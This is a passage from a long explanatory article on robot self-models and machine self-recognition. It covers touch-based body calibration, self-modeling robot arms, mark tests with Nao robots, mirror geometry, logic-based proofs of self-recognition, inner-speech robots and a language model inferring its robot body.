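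movement of the hand = Jacobian × change in joint angles

Suppose that near the edge of the image, each degree of elbow movement shifts the hand by 4 pixels. If the elbow bends another 30 degrees after the hand disappears, the robot can estimate that the hand is about 120 pixels beyond where it was last visible. In practice, the rate changes with posture, so the robot has to add up many small steps. When the hand touches a sensor on the face, the robot stores the hand's estimated position as the sensor's position. Repeated touches build up a layout of the face. But errors in the small steps add up, and the robot cannot see its hand to correct them.

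*Imagery and Mental Simulation*, a page by Japan's science funding agency, JST, describes a later model from Asada's project that received no images. The model learned where on the face a touch was and what shape was there, then combined the two. The result resembled a visual representation of a face.

In *Automatic kinematic chain calibration using artificial skin* (2014), Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues used double touch to correct a body map that engineers had already written. Their robot, iCub, is a child-sized humanoid with touch sensors in its skin. Its software contained the length of each arm segment and the orientation of each joint, but a real robot always differs slightly from its plans. Engineers usually measure these differences with a camera or laser tracker. The researchers instead had iCub touch its left forearm with its right hand.

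The joint readings then give two estimates of where the contact is, one calculated along the right arm to the hand and the other along the left arm to the patch of skin. If the stored lengths and angles are correct, the estimates agree. Otherwise there is a gap between them, and a program adjusts the stored values to make this sum as small as possible:

sum over all touches of (distance between the two estimates)²

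A robot can work out which arm segment is wrong in its body map by comparing touches made in many postures. In a single touch, a right forearm mapped as too long and a left upper arm mapped as too short could produce the same gap, but errors in different segments produce different patterns of gaps as the posture changes.

*Incremental adaptation of a robot body schema based on touch events* (2018) describes this approach as highly effective but notes that it requires sensitive skin and does not allow for errors in the joint readings. If the sensor in an elbow reads two degrees too high, the program may compensate by wrongly changing the length of the forearm in its body map.

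### Using a mirror as a teacher

A robot can learn from touch where its parts are, but not what it looks like from outside. In *The robot in the mirror*, Steels and Spranger (2008) let humanoid robots learn this from their reflections. Each robot performed an action in front of a mirror and linked its motor command with the shape it saw. A robot that has linked the sight of a raised arm with the command for raising its own can recognise the action in another robot and copy it. The robots also developed shared names for actions by playing a game in which they asked one another to perform them.

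Steels and Spranger's set-up treated the reflection as the robot's own from the start, so the robots did not have to discover this. That avoided a chicken-and-egg problem mentioned by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a subject may have to recognise itself in a mirror before it can learn from the mirror what it looks like. What the robots learned also applies to any other robot of the same design, so a robot cannot use it to tell whose arm is in the picture.

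### What a self-model has to do

A body map may be just a list that pairs patches of skin with arm positions, but a self-model must also allow prediction and correction. This definition depends on what the stored information can be used for, so the format does not matter. The roboticist Hod Lipson worked on three robots that store information about their bodies in very different ways, and all three have self-models by this definition.

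*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that started without information about how its parts fitted together and had no camera. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. Several different bodies can explain one tilt, so the robot next chose the movement for which their predictions differed most, because the result would count against at least one of them. After repeating this process, it used the best candidate to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the old predictions no longer matched the robot's movements, and it inferred its new shape and found a different way of walking. The robot therefore had a self-model in the full sense.

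In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) modelled the entire shape of a robot arm from images. They placed five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, around and above the arm and recorded 7,888 poses as it moved at random, taking about eight seconds per pose. From these recordings, a neural network learned to predict how far any point in space is from the arm's surface, given the angles of the joints. Points at a distance of zero lie on the surface. By checking every point on an obstacle, a planning program can use the network to determine whether the arm would hit it, even in a pose the arm has never taken.

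The predicted shape was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also reused part of the network to predict the position of the arm's tip. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained only on this task. They then gave the simulated arm 100 targets to reach around a block. The planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

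To test whether the model could be corrected, Chen and colleagues disconnected one motor on the real arm, leaving the joint stuck at 90 degrees. The model's prediction errors rose, signaling a change. A program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's new shape. One angle stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, so the program identified that motor as failed. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program identified a change in shape. The researchers had set the program to choose between these two faults and did not test both together. In either case, the model recovered after about eight minutes of training on 50 new poses.

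Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, needed only one ordinary camera. It took 12,000 small images of an arm with four joints, of which 2,000 served as a final test. For every point along a line of sight, a network estimates whether the arm occupies the point and whether the camera can see it. Adding these up gives the brightness of one pixel in a predicted silhouette:

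pixel = sum along the line of sight of (occupied × visible)

Training reduces the difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one. A single camera normally sees only one side of the arm, but when the arm turns 30 degrees at its base, the camera sees what it would have seen by moving 30 degrees around a stationary arm. Hu and colleagues programmed this equivalence for the two base joints, so the robot did not have to learn it.

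The model's silhouettes were closer to the real ones than those from two simpler methods, one using a random training image and the other using the training image with the most similar joint angles. Its advantage over the second method suggests that the model had learned more than a collection of remembered poses. Using the model, the arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles whose positions it was given in advance. Hu and colleagues then replaced one segment with a bent one and retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images, which made its predictions match the arm again.

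In the experiments, the robot learned from a fixed camera rather than a mirror, although a photo caption from Columbia Engineering, the researchers' own school, describes it as learning from its reflection. The researchers painted the arms black and blue and used a colour filter to mark which pixels belonged to the robot. In front of a real mirror, the filter would have marked the reflected arm too. Like Steels and Spranger's robots, this one never had to find out which image was its own.

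Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged their model by its images and could not directly measure its accuracy in three dimensions. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) shows that image quality can be a misleading guide to that accuracy. It compares two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the axes of its joints. The two produced images of similar quality, but the average error in predicting the position of the arm's tip was 34.19 mm with axes estimated from images and 2.49 mm with axes calculated from measured tip positions. On a real arm with six joints, the median error was 6.4 mm for a model with measured axes and 11.7 mm for one that started from the arm's nominal dimensions and was then calibrated.

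The task is difficult partly because some movements are barely visible. One segment of the simulated arm was a smooth cylinder, which looks almost the same when it turns about its own axis. That rotation would move a touch sensor on the cylinder's surface, so self-touch could supply information that the images lack.

### Reaching for a sticker without a mirror

None of these self-models gives a robot a reason to touch a mark. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated agent that reaches for a sticker on its arm without a mirror or an instruction. The agent has no vision and senses the sticker by touch, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees could see their mark but not feel it. Kim and colleagues call the agent an infant, although its body is little more than a moving right arm and a stationary left one.

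In the simplest version, the right hand can occupy five places, numbered 0 to 4, and the left arm has touch sensors at places 1, 2 and 3. The agent moves at random for 10,000 steps and counts how often each combination of touch and hand position occurs. With no sticker on the arm, the agent feels a touch at place 2 only when its hand is there. Kim and colleagues call this table of frequencies a self-prior. The agent then favours actions it expects to produce familiar sensations.

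Now a caregiver puts a sticker at place 1 while the hand is at place 4. The agent feels a touch where its hand is not, which has never happened before. Surprise, the standard measure of how unusual a sensation is, equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the sensation's probability. If the hand spends a fifth of its time at each place, every normal sensation has a surprise of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A sensation with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2. The agent can stay still, move left or move right, so there are 81 sequences of four moves. It compares them all and tends to choose one that brings its hand to place 1. There the hand covers the sticker, and the agent feels exactly what it would feel touching its bare arm.

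Kim and colleagues then left a sticker at place 3 for 20,000 more random steps. The constant touch became familiar, and the agent no longer reached for that sticker consistently, though it still reached for one at place 1. Chimpanzees similarly lose interest in a harmless mark.

A more detailed version has jointed arms and 2,400 touch sensors. It learns the effects of its own actions, which are built into the simple version. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent reached for a sticker and kept its hand there until the sticker came off. The simulator removed the sticker after ten steps of contact, so the agent did not have to learn to peel it. Across 64 runs, reaching reduced the expected mismatch with familiar sensations, and removal reduced it further. The agent needed joint readings as well as touch, because a sticker and a fingertip can each feel like a single point of pressure on the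 arm.

This could address the problem that machines have no itch or curiosity to make them touch a mark, because the agent's motive comes from its record of what its body normally feels like. But adding vision would not be enough for a mirror test. Kim and colleagues expect that a visual version would reach for rarely seen objects outside its body, so an agent that saw a red spot in a mirror might reach for the glass.

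Other simulations aim at more lifelike experience. *Baby Sophia* (2025) gives a simulated infant extra rewards for touching new parts of its body. This makes self-touch more likely, but the designers supply part of the motive. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026) transfers babies' recorded movements to humanoid bodies to reconstruct what the babies might have sensed as they moved.

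### Calibration tables, tools and a first mirror

A factory robot may come with a calibration table that lists the lengths of its segments and the offsets of its joints. The robot can use the table to predict where its hand will be in a posture it has never taken. But if a collision bends the arm, the table stays wrong until a technician measures the arm again, so the robot has no self-model in the sense used here. iCub stores similar numbers but can revise them by touching itself. Its table and its method of revision together form a limited self-model, which cannot account for a missing finger by changing the stored lengths. Chen and colleagues' arm can represent much larger changes, but it needs five surrounding cameras to detect them.

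A held tool makes the boundary of the body less clear. After retraining, Chen and colleagues' model included the plastic stick as part of the arm. This was useful because the stick could reach and hit things as the arm could. If someone removed the stick, the model would be wrong again until the next retraining. A robot that changes tools often would do better to store the arm and each tool separately.

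The methods used to find a body also disagree about what belongs to it:

| Object | Moves on command | Joint angles determine its position | Touching it produces a double touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with sensitive skin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stick fixed to the hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote-controlled car | Yes | No | No |
| Reflection of the arm | Yes | Only while the mirror and the robot's base stay still | No |

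Contingency tracking classifies all four as self. A model that predicts positions from joint angles excludes the car, because the car's position depends on where it has already driven. Double touch is the narrowest criterion and also excludes the stick, unless the stick has its own touch sensors.

A good self-model does not guarantee that a robot will pass the mirror test. A robot could have an excellent self-model, including a complete map of its face, without ever having seen a mirror. If a researcher put a paper dot on its forehead and placed it in front of one, the robot could predict to the millimetre where its arm would go, and could touch its forehead at once if it had a reason to. But the self-model would give it no reason to connect the arm behind the glass with its own, since no joint angles would put its arm there. The robot might treat the reflection as an obstacle or another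 robot. It would lack Nico's ability to notice that the reflection moves when its own motors run, and it would also need a way to convert a place in the reflection into a place on its body.

Some evidence suggests a similar gap in animals. Macaques normally fail the mark test, but Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which macaques did better after training with a laser they could feel. The training let them link a spot they saw in the mirror with a sensation on their skin.

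Practice reaching for touches on their own bodies seems to help human infants recognise themselves in a mirror. Lisa Chinn and colleagues gave some infants this practice, and Neuroscience News' *Touch and See* reports that these infants recognised themselves earlier than those in two control groups. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* reports that the infants who touched their faces more often recognised themselves about two months earlier than is typical.

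## Finding a mark on one's own face

Hoffmann and colleagues divided the mirror test into steps and built a robot that carries out a simplified version of them. Subjects that fail at different steps should behave differently, so a tester who watches closely may be able to tell which step a subject failed.

### The steps from a reflection to a touch

The process model draws on two theories that the psychologist Robert Mitchell published in 1993. In his inductive theory, a subject is likely to pass if it can do kinesthetic-visual matching and understands that mirrors give accurate, simultaneous images of what is in front of them. His deductive theory relies more on reasoning about objects. The subject sees its hand in the mirror, knows that its hand is continuous with its body, and concludes that the figure attached to the reflected hand is its own body. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the matching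 and the understanding of mirrors but left out the reasoning about objects, which would be very hard to build, and hoped that a robot could manage without it.

A subject first has to look at the mirror. If it doesn't, its failure is not evidence that it can't recognize itself. It then has to identify the image as its own, from its movement, its appearance or both. A subject that cannot do this may mistake the reflection for a stranger and threaten it, or it may see the stranger's spot, check its own face for a similar one, and seem to pass.

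Next, the subject has to notice that something about its face is new. Without any record of its usual face, it might use the mirror to pick food from its teeth and still overlook a faint mark. It would probably notice a bright red spot, which is conspicuous on any face. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn that a subject may pass the test without comparing its reflection to a remembered face. A tester could check for this comparison by covering up a freckle, since only a subject that remembers the freckle would notice it was missing.

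A subject that notices the mark but has no motive to touch it will just look. A subject with a motive still has to work out where the mark is on its body, or it may reach for the glass. It could calculate the mark's position in space, or it could use a facial landmark, noting that the mark is just above the left eye and reaching there as it would for an itch. Hoffmann and colleagues think animals and infants more likely use landmarks, because calculating the position requires a very mature understanding of mirrors. How they turn a place in the mirror into a place on the body is still an open question.

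A subject can also reach for the mark in several ways. It might plan the whole movement in advance, watch its hand in the mirror and steer it towards the mark, or touch its face near the mark and feel its way from there. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest using distorting mirrors to find out how much a subject relies on watching its hand. They also propose recording whether subjects touch the right spot on the wrong side of the face. This mistake might mean that the subject takes the reflection for someone else facing it. A mark on the subject's left brow would then appear to be on the other individual's right brow, and the subject might check its own right brow.

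Evidence from patients suggests that some of these abilities are separate in people. Woźniak (2024), in *How to grow a self*, describes mirror agnosia, in which people no longer understand how mirrors work, and mirrored-self misidentification, in which they fail to recognise their reflection but can still use mirrors. Identification can also depend on the view. According to *Owning the body in the mirror*, some patients attribute their own paralysed arm to someone else when they look at it directly, but accept it as theirs in a mirror.

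### How the Nao robot finds a mark

Hoffmann and colleagues used Nao, a small humanoid robot with a camera in its head. Nao first had to learn what its face normally looks like in a mirror. In a simulator, they collected 1,300 greyscale images of its reflection with its head turned by up to 5 degrees, and trained neural networks on 80% of them to reproduce the face.

The researchers compared two kinds of network. An autoencoder compresses the current image into a short code and rebuilds the face from that code. Because it was trained only on clean faces, it tends to leave a sticker out of the rebuilt face. The other network, a decoder, receives the two angles of the head instead of the current image, and generates the face that the robot should see at those angles.

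With either network, the robot subtracts the expected face from the face in the camera image. A sticker leaves a large difference, known as reconstruction error, because the network did not draw it. But the networks also draw some ordinary features badly, such as the eyes and patches of reflected light. The program therefore records the average error μ and the variance σ² of each pixel on ordinary images, and it scores each pixel of a new image by

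score = (|seen − expected| − μ) / σ²

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a cheek pixel normally has an average error of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0004. If a sticker raises the error to 0.30, the score is 0.28/0.0004, or 700. An eye pixel might have an average error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01, so the same error of 0.30 scores only 20. These invented values show how the formula keeps a glint in the eye from counting as a mark. The drawback is that a real sticker over the eye would get the same low score as the glint.

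The program keeps the pixels that score above a threshold and ignores any patch of fewer than 30 pixels. It treats the highest-scoring remaining patch as the mark.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the networks on the remaining 260 images, adding a small square of random colour at a random place in each. Both networks reproduced the face with a mean squared error of about 0.01, or a typical error of a tenth of the range from black to white. They also located the marks about equally well. The correction for variance mattered more than the choice of network. Without it, many parts of the face stood out and the program often failed to isolate the mark. Even with it, the edges of the face sometimes stood out, and the eyes interfered with detection.

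The accuracy measure was lenient because it counted only the share of the detected area that lay on the mark, so missing half of the mark did not lower the score. Every test image also contained a mark, so the results do not show how often the program would wrongly detect one on a clean face.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the decoder on 800 mirror images of a real Nao. To teach the robot to reach for marks at various places on its face, they manually moved its head and left arm until its hand was close to each mark, then recorded the joint angles and the mark's position in the image. A second, much smaller network learned to convert a mark's two image coordinates into five joint angles, two for the head and three for the arm.

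In the final tests, the researchers used sticky notes of different colours and sizes as marks and moved them after each reach. They present three trials in which the robot reached for the note. They then repeated the training and the test with a second Nao, which had custom covers and pressure-sensitive skin on its face, and present three more trials. The six examples show that the method can work on two very different faces, but the researchers give no success rate for either robot, so its reliability is unknown. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a mark outside the face could make the arm move in unintended ways, because the second network was trained only with marks on the face.

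### What the robot learned and what its builders supplied

| Step | How the Nao robot managed it |
|---|---|
| Finding the head in the image | In the simulated images, the program matched a sample picture of a robot head |
| Identifying the face as its own | The researchers assumed this step |
| Knowing its usual face | The robot learned this from mirror images |
| Noticing the mark | The program compared the image with the learned face, using thresholds that the researchers chose |
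| Having a reason to touch it | The researchers programmed the robot to reach for any mark it detected |
| Reaching the right place | The robot learned this from postures that the researchers set by hand |

The robot never had to determine whether the face in the mirror was its own. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot could do so using cues other than appearance, such as those Lanillos and colleagues used with TIAGo. As built, the Nao would probably have touched its own face if shown a photograph of a Nao with a sticker on it.

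The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can notice a mark by comparing its reflection with a learned expectation, without a description of marks. It is much weaker evidence about reaching, because the researchers had already shown the robot which postures go with which places in the image. The robot also stood at a fixed distance from the mirror, and the network that controlled its arm received no information about the mirror's distance or angle. A robot would need to use some geometry to reach the mark if the mirror moved.

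### Where a reflection appears to be

A point in front of a flat mirror appears to be the same distance behind it. Suppose a robot faces a mirror from 50 cm away and has a sticker on its forehead. Three numbers, in centimetres, can give the sticker's position: its distance in front of the glass, its distance to the right of the robot's midline, and its height above the floor.

sticker: (50, 4, 116)

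reflection: (−50, 4, 116)

Only the first number changes, and the minus sign means the point is behind the glass. The sticker stays on the robot's right and at the same height. A robot that treats the reflection as an ordinary object will try to reach a point 100 cm in front of its face and hit the mirror. A robot that knows where the mirror is can instead reverse the sign and find the sticker on its forehead.

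A mirror can stand at any angle, so the general rule uses a point **m** on its surface and an arrow **n** of length 1 at right angles to it. The reflection of a point **p** is

**p′** = **p** − 2[(**p** − **m**) · **n**] **n**

The expression in square brackets is the point's distance from the mirror. Subtracting it once moves the point to the glass, and subtracting it again moves the point the same distance behind the glass. Applying the formula to the reflection gives back the original point, so the robot can also use it to get from the image to its body.

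The calculation is sensitive to the mirror's angle. Turning the mirror in the example by 3 degrees about the spot directly in front of the sticker shifts the reflection by 2 × 50 × sin 3°, or about 5 cm. A robot that still uses the old angle could reach for its nose instead of its brow. *Through the Looking Glass* (2021) describes a robot that uses a mirror to see behind obstacles, for which a shift of a few degrees caused significant errors. The robot corrected for such shifts by comparing its arm's reflection with a direct view of the arm.

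A robot can locate a mirror if it knows where some part of its body is and can measure where that part's reflection appears. The mirror lies halfway between the two points, at a right angle to the line joining them. *Mirror-Aware Neural Humans* (2023), which reconstructs people's poses from images that include a mirror, works out which way the mirror faces from a person's ankle and its reflection. It also describes two equivalent ways to treat the image, either as a real camera's view of a mirrored person behind the glass or as a virtual camera's view of the real person from behind the glass. The virtual camera is convenient for a robot, which can treat the mirror as an extra camera pointed at its body.

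### Nico and the mirror's viewpoint

In *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, Hart and Scassellati (2012) gave this ability to Nico, the Yale robot that had earlier classified its reflection by timing. Nico first watched its arm directly and learned how the arm was built, how it moved, and where the hand should appear to its cameras. It then held its hand in several poses in front of a mirror. Because it could calculate the hand's actual position in each pose, its program could search for one virtual camera position that explained all the reflections.

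Hart and Scassellati compared the hand positions that Nico measured with those that its arm model predicted.

| How Nico saw its hand | Mean error in space | Mean error in the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 5.12 mm | 5.66 pixels |
| In the mirror | 31.55 mm | 18.47 pixels |

The error in space was about six times as large with the mirror. Some loss of accuracy is expected, since the reflected hand is farther from the cameras and any mistake about the mirror's position adds to the other errors. An error of 3 cm may be acceptable for noticing an obstacle, but a robot reaching for a mark on its forehead with that much error might hit its eye instead.

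Nico used what it had learned about its body to learn about the mirror, which is the reverse of what a mark test requires. The same geometry can be used to find a mark on the body from its reflection, so Nico had much of what it would need to locate one. It recognised its hand by a visual marker attached to it, so it did not have to work out whose hand it was seeing. Another robot's hand with the same marker could have misled it.

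The press nevertheless reported a much bigger achievement. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* announced that Nico had passed the mirror test, but in the same article Hart distinguished the work from Gallup's 1970 test, describing it as "specifically about the robot being able to use a mirror for spatial reasoning". BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* was more careful and presented the full test as a goal. Gizmodo's *No, we didn’t just create a self-aware robot* corrected the exaggerated reports, but it gives Nico's error as two centimetres, which is smaller than the published average.

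Hart hoped to attempt a mark test. He told Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, and that he would then change its appearance and have it find the difference in a reflection. This plan improves on the Nao method because a difference from a three-dimensional model already has a place on the body, whereas a difference from a flat picture still has to be translated into a movement. In the same article, Ambarish Goswami of the Honda Research Institute dismissed the kind of self-awareness under test as "purely an image-processing program". That is a fair description of the Nao's mark detector, but it fits Nico less well because Nico related the images to the position of its own arm.

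### Two robots and an empty frame

Suppose two identical Nao robots, Ada and Ben, face each other through an empty frame. Both run the program of Hoffmann and colleagues and have learned their usual faces in a real mirror. Ben has a sticker above his right eye, and Ada has none. Ada's camera shows a familiar face with something new on the left side of the picture. In a mirror, that would be the left side of her own face, so she touches her clean left brow. Ben sees a clean face and leaves his sticker alone.

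Ada detected the sticker correctly, so better mark detection would not help. Her program can explain a Nao's face only as her own. Woźniak makes a similar point about the brain, which can recognise a cause only if it already has a model of it. Someone with no model of a wallaby may see one as an odd kangaroo. Ada needs a second explanation, "another robot like me", and evidence that can favour one over the other.

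A small asymmetry in their appearance might be enough for Ada to tell her reflection from Ben. If every Nao had a serial number on its left cheek, Ada would see the number reversed and on the left in a mirror, but the right way round and on the right when she faced Ben. If their faces were perfectly symmetrical, she would have to act to tell the two apart.

Ada could raise her left or right arm at random ten times and watch the figure in the frame. A reflection would raise the arm on the same side of the picture every time. If Ben also raises an arm each time but chooses independently, the probability that he matches her all ten times is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A few mismatches should stop her from treating his face as her own.

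Identical robots may not choose independently, however. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, so if Ada and Ben started with the same value, they would make the same choices at the same moments. Ada would then mistake Ben for her reflection if she tested only timing. She could still tell the difference by checking which side the movement is on. When both robots raise their right arms, Ben's goes up on the left of Ada's picture, while her reflection's would go up on the right.

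Ada can also use geometry to check whether she is facing a mirror. Suppose that she holds her hand 50 cm from the frame and 20 cm to her right, and that Ben does the same on his side. Any two points can be reflections of each other in some flat mirror, so a mirror could explain this single observation, but it would have to stand at about 22 degrees to the frame. If each robot then moves its hand another 20 cm to its own right, the required angle becomes about 39 degrees. A real mirror doesn't turn when someone moves an arm, so Ada can conclude that there is no mirror. Nico's search for one viewpoint that fits several poses could provide this kind of check, although Hart and Scassellati did not use it that way.

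Ada might also discover the mistake while she is reaching. In front of a mirror, she would see a hand approach the sticker and cover it. Through the frame, she would see Ben's sticker stay uncovered as her own hand neared her brow. If she steers by what she sees, she can stop before she touches her face. But the Nao program sends the arm to its final posture without checking, so Ada would finish the movement. Touch sensors in her fingers might then detect that there is no sticker, which could keep her from repeating the mistake.

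The hardest case is a partner that copies Ada's movements as a mirror would, on the same side and without delay. If Ben did this perfectly, even bringing his hand to his sticker as Ada reached for her brow, she could not tell him from a reflection by moving and watching. But she could still put her hand through the frame. If it passes the place where the glass should be, the face and its sticker are really on the other side.

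## Reaching "that is me" by reasoning or language

A machine can also recognize itself through words or symbols, by deriving or stating that an image, a voice or a body is its own. A robot may prove this in a formal logic, or a language model may write it in English.

Written arguments are easier to inspect than neural networks. If a system concludes "that is me" through a written argument, some premise has to connect what it perceives with itself. A reader can look for that premise and ask where it came from.

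### The mirror test as a proof

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, a computer scientist, began this kind of analysis in *Towards a Logic-based Analysis and Simulation of the Mirror Test* (2011). His work with Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute led to Cogito, a simulated robot that passes the mirror test by deduction. In 2015, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, published its premises. In plain English, the argument runs:

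1. When I waved left, the figure in front of me waved left.
2. When I waved right, it waved right.
3. Any agent that twice does what I do, at the same moment, is my mirror reflection.
4. So this figure is my reflection.
5. The figure has a red splotch on its head.
6. If my reflection has a red splotch, I have one too.
7. So I have a red splotch.

Further premises are that Cogito wants to have no splotch and knows that wiping its forehead removes one. A planning rule derives an intention to wipe from these premises.

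The logic has two symbols for the robot, an ordinary name and I*, which stands for the robot as it thinks of itself. A belief about I* does not let the robot prove the same thing about anything it knows by name. The first four lines use only the ordinary name. I* enters in line 6, which lets the robot infer from a splotch on a named robot's reflection that the splotch is on "me". The researchers wrote line 6 themselves. People need the same knowledge to use a mirror, but they have to learn it.

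Line 3 is the weakest premise. A partner that waved left or right at random would match Cogito twice in a row one time in four, and a deliberate mimic would match every time. The premise also does not specify how Cogito's vision program labels a wave. When Cogito raises its left arm, the figure in the mirror seems to raise its own right arm. If the program named arms from the figure's point of view, a real reflection would never satisfy line 3, but a robot that faced Cogito and raised the same arm each time would.

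One of the published formulas also has Cogito believe at every moment that it has no splotch, which conflicts with line 7. A working robot would need a way to drop the old belief.

### Three robots and a silencing pill

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test in 2005. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills do nothing, and two make a robot unable to speak. A tester asks each robot which pill it received, and the robot has to prove its answer. Two of the robots get silencing pills. The third gets a harmless one, and can discover this only from being able to talk.

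Bringsjord and colleagues ran the test on three Nao robots. Taps on sensors in their heads stood in for the pills, and the researchers muted two robots without giving their programs that information. When the tester asked the question, each robot used a theorem prover to try to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill. The provers failed for lack of information, so each robot tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It added this fact to its stored knowledge, ran the prover again and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

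| Line of the argument | Where the robot gets it |
|---|---|
| 1. A robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards. | The researchers told all three robots. |
| 2. I took either a silencing pill or a harmless one before the question. | The researchers told the robot. |
| 3. I said "I don't know" after the question. | The robot adds this after speaking. It links the voice to "I". |
| 4. If I had taken a silencing pill, I could not have said that. | This follows from lines 1 and 2. |
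| 5. I did not take a silencing pill. | This follows from lines 3 and 4. |
| 6. I took a harmless pill. | This follows from lines 2 and 5. |

Line 3 of the proof needs "I said it", but a microphone can establish only that somebody said "I don't know". Bringsjord and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that a robot would combine sound with other feedback, such as the vibration of its voice, and conclude that the speaker was either itself or something that sounded very like it. They did not model this process. In a version set in a virtual world, the program gave the character line 3, with I* already in it, once it had displayed its message. A person then had to type the question again to restart the prover. Bringsjord and colleagues report that the physical robot heard itself, but they don't explain how it identified the voice as its own.

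The two muted robots had also just tried to say "I don't know". If all three robots tried at the same moment, each one sent a command to speak and then heard the words. A robot that relied on timing alone, as Nico did with its arm, would have classified the voice as its own, so both muted robots would have wrongly concluded that they had taken a harmless pill. To avoid this mistake, a robot would have to predict more about its own voice, such as how loud it should sound at the robot's own microphones.

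*Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brody, Barham and colleagues, 2016) proposes tying a robot's symbol for itself to an analogue of efference copy, which in animals is a copy of a motor command that the brain can compare with the sensory input that follows. A robot built this way might work out line 3 for itself. The copy alone would not be enough, because the muted robots would have one too. They would also have to detect that the sound they expected from their own loudspeakers never came.

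Bringsjord does not believe that any of these robots is self-conscious. He thinks self-consciousness requires conscious experience, which he holds a mere machine cannot have, though he adds that some of his co-authors may disagree. He aims only to reproduce the logical structure of self-consciousness. The experiment meets that aim by showing that a robot can reason correctly about itself once it has a premise about itself.

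*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (Oktar, Okur and Turkan, 2020) proposes a text-only mirror test, in which a program exchanges messages with an unknown partner and must decide whether the partner is someone else, a mimic or itself. The "mirror" is a partner that pastes each of the program's messages back. A program could detect this by sending a random string of letters and checking whether the same string returned. But a mimic that instantly pasted back every message would behave exactly like the mirror, so no exchange of messages could distinguish them. Oktar and colleagues nevertheless argue that an agent that passes should have, or be able to acquire, an "inner voice".

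### A robot that talks itself through recognition

Most earlier robots compared the movements they saw with the movements they made. The robot in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) instead converts its signals into symbols, reasons about them by talking to itself, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

The approach grew out of *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020), which two psychologists co-wrote. In *What robots want?* (2021), a related study of robots that cooperate with people, Pipitone and Chella built inner speech into the humanoid robot Pepper using speech software and ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought. Programmers using ACT-R write rules such as "if you see a plate and have a fork, look for a knife", and a sentence the robot produces can then trigger the next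 rule. The robot speaks aloud, so people nearby can hear its "inner" speech.

A mirror experiment with Pepper appears in Antonio Chella's 2026 book *Può un robot emozionarsi?*, which the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti reviewed. According to Manzotti (2026), in *Il robot emozionato*, the robot stood before its reflection with a surgical mask on its face and talked through what it saw. The monologue can be read as answers to a series of unspoken questions:

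| Implied question | Pepper's answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What is there? | A figure is in front of me. | A program that detects figures |
| What kind of thing is it? | It seems to be a robot like me. | A description of Pepper's own appearance |
| Whose image is it? | It is a reflection of myself. | A premise that links the image to "me" |
| What follows from the mask? | The mask must be on my face too. | Knowledge of how mirrors work |
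| What should I do? | I should investigate. | A rule for dealing with discrepancies |

Pepper's conclusion depends on its third answer. In the lines Manzotti quotes, Pepper goes from "like me" to "myself" without giving evidence that would rule out a second Pepper in a mask. Its fourth answer is Cogito's line 6 in ordinary language.

Pipitone and Chella's outcome measure is the robot's conclusion about whose image it sees. A correct conclusion doesn't show that the robot's speech helped, because the same rules could run without it. Switching off the speech while keeping the rules and camera input the same would test whether it did. Pipitone and Chella cite psychological evidence that inner speech matters for mirror self-recognition in people, but it can't be necessary for every kind of subject, since Gallup's chimpanzees passed without language.

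Manzotti, who worked with Chella on machine consciousness some 25 years ago, admires the engineering but warns readers against taking the monologue literally. He argues that words such as "me" and "here" anchor a sentence to a speaker or a place, and that using them correctly does not prove there is a self. He also argues that a robot can describe its actions in language without having inner thoughts. He compares inferring such thoughts to supposing that a calculator contains the number 3 because it can add 3 and 5. He says Chella does not make this mistake.

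### Gemini and the wheeled robot

Cogito and the Nao robots produced their sentences from premises that a person wrote. A large language model can produce such sentences without a hand-written proof. *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one could work out from sensor data alone what body it had. The 2026 revision replaces "self-awareness" in the title with "self-recognition".

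The researchers connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a Mecabot Pro, a 10.8 kg four-wheeled robot that can move in any direction. The experiment used no mirror. Each observation contained the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, and a camera image. The researchers rounded the numbers to one decimal place. Gemini also received a summary of its previous answers and wrote a new one for the next round.

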